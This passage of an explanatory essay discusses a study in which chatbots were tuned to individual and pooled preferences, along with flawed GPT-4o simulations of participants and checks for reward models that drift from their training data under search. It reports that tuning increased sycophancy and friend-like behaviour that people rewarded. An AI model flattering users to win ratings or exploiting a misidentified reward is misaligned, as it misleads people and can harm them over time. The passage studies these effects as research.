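| Rating out of 100, compared with base | +5.8 | +4.3 | – | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment, compared with base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models clearly beat the base model, but the individual model only just beat the pooled one. When participants chose an opening answer from one of these two models, they chose the individual model's about 53% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The two didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after the full conversation, but the individual model's ratings were significantly higher, by 1.5 points. The pooled model, which didn't use information about who was asking, achieved about three-quarters of the individual model's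 ratings gain over the base model.

The prompted model's poor performance is weaker evidence against written descriptions than it seems. Its opening answers were the shortest, and adjusting for length removed much of the penalty. Kirk and colleagues also note that they used fairly small models and didn't optimise the prompts.

This experiment provides strong evidence about satisfaction. The judges were the people whose preferences the researchers had used, and they judged blind. The advantage of tuning persisted after two years and on a new subject. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described what they wanted.

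This is much weaker evidence that tuning identified anyone's preferences. A model can please most people by learning what most people like, and the pooled model did. Even the individual model's small lead may not come from personalization, because the two models also differed in design and training objective. Giving each participant a model tuned to a stranger as well would have tested this.

Participants' sense of being understood doesn't show whether a model has identified the rule behind their preferences either. They also picked the opening answer that felt most personalised, and in 79% of cases it was the one they liked best. The pooled model felt more personalised than the base model, even though it had no information about who was asking. The prompted model had been given a description of the person but felt the least personalised.

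The small gap doesn't show that people want the same things, though. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised. If people return to the same subjects, a model can learn, for example, what people who ask about religion tend to want without knowing who they are. The pooled data also included the participants' earlier ratings.

### What people rewarded

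Tuning made the opening answers 71 characters longer on average, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 1.6. After adjusting for length, the individual model still had a clear advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that individual tuning captured something beyond a liking for long answers. That seems reasonable, but it could still have captured a quality that nearly everyone likes.

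They also had another language model score every conversation for four traits on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Trait | Change due to tuning | Change in a person's rating for each extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | No significant effect |

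The last column compares conversations of the same length that match on the other traits. The results are associations, because the researchers didn't edit the answers to add or remove flattery. Still, tuning increased the three traits that people rewarded.

Whether sycophancy is a shortcut feature here depends on why people rewarded it. One person may enjoy agreement for its own sake, so a flattering model has learned part of their rule. Another may want good advice and rate an agreeable answer highly because it sounds right. Both would give the same rating at the end of a short conversation. Asking the second person again a month later, after the advice had gone wrong, might reveal the difference. Kirk and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, and worry that these traits could harm people over time.

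### Simulated participants

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographic details and written statements about values and AI. In one version it ranked the real person's conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations first.

For comparison, they checked how well people agreed with themselves, by testing whether each person's ratings put the conversations in the same order as their explicit ranking.

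| | Picked the person's favourite | Kendall's correlation with the person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

The last row only approximates a self-consistency ceiling. People gave both answers about the same conversations within minutes of each other, and their answers might be less consistent if given on different days. But the gap is too large for this to explain much of it.

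Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the real ones, but they covered only four models, two of which were clearly better than the others. The version of GPT-4o that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the real order in the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

The simulated participants also favored the model listed first. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked that model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, although the order was random. Real people ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. GPT-4o was also a far more flattering user than real people, and it tended to discuss familiar policy debates instead of the sensitive or recent subjects that some people chose.

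These problems don't undermine the simulated travellers in the flight studies, because the researchers set the rule themselves and only needed a program to follow it. But GPT-4o had to guess a real person's rule from a short profile. Newer simulations may do better, since GPT-4o is no longer a current model and Kirk and colleagues note that better ways of simulating people exist. Developers who rely on them would still need to check individual predictions against real people, because most of the errors didn't show in the averages here.

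### Staying close to the training data

A misidentified reward often does no harm if the system stays close to the data on which it learned. In the example with remote flats, an assistant that searches 100 flats does better than one that picks at random. The robots failed because they could reach situations that the training runs never covered. A chatbot choosing between two ordinary drafts has much less room to go wrong.

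Even when the options come from a familiar source, searching changes which ones the system ends up with. Remote flats make up 0.1% of the listings but about 10% of the choices of an assistant that searches 100 listings. The developer therefore has to compare the training data with the options the system chooses, not with all the options it considers.

A classifier trained to tell the chosen options from the training ones can help check whether the system has moved away from its training data. If it can't tell them apart, they are probably similar in the features it uses. Tien and colleagues used one to estimate how far their robots had moved from the training data. For the feeding robot, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward model had information about the food and 45.7 when it didn't, and the reward with the higher estimate was in fact the worse one. In other comparisons the differences were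 small and sometimes went the wrong way, so a low figure is only mildly reassuring. A classifier also can't detect differences that nobody recorded, so if the listings leave out commute times, it can't tell a remote flat from any other cheap one.

The more direct check is to ask the person about the system's choices. The developer can show them a chosen option beside one that the system passed over, without saying which is which, and record how often they prefer the chosen one. The developer can repeat this check as the system searches 10 options, then 100, then 1,000. If the model's scores for the chosen options keep rising while the person prefers those options less often, the system is searching too many options.

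This doesn't have to take many questions. If the flat-hunter inspects 30 flats chosen by the assistant that searches 100, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be remote. With 30 random flats from the same listings, the chance is 3%.
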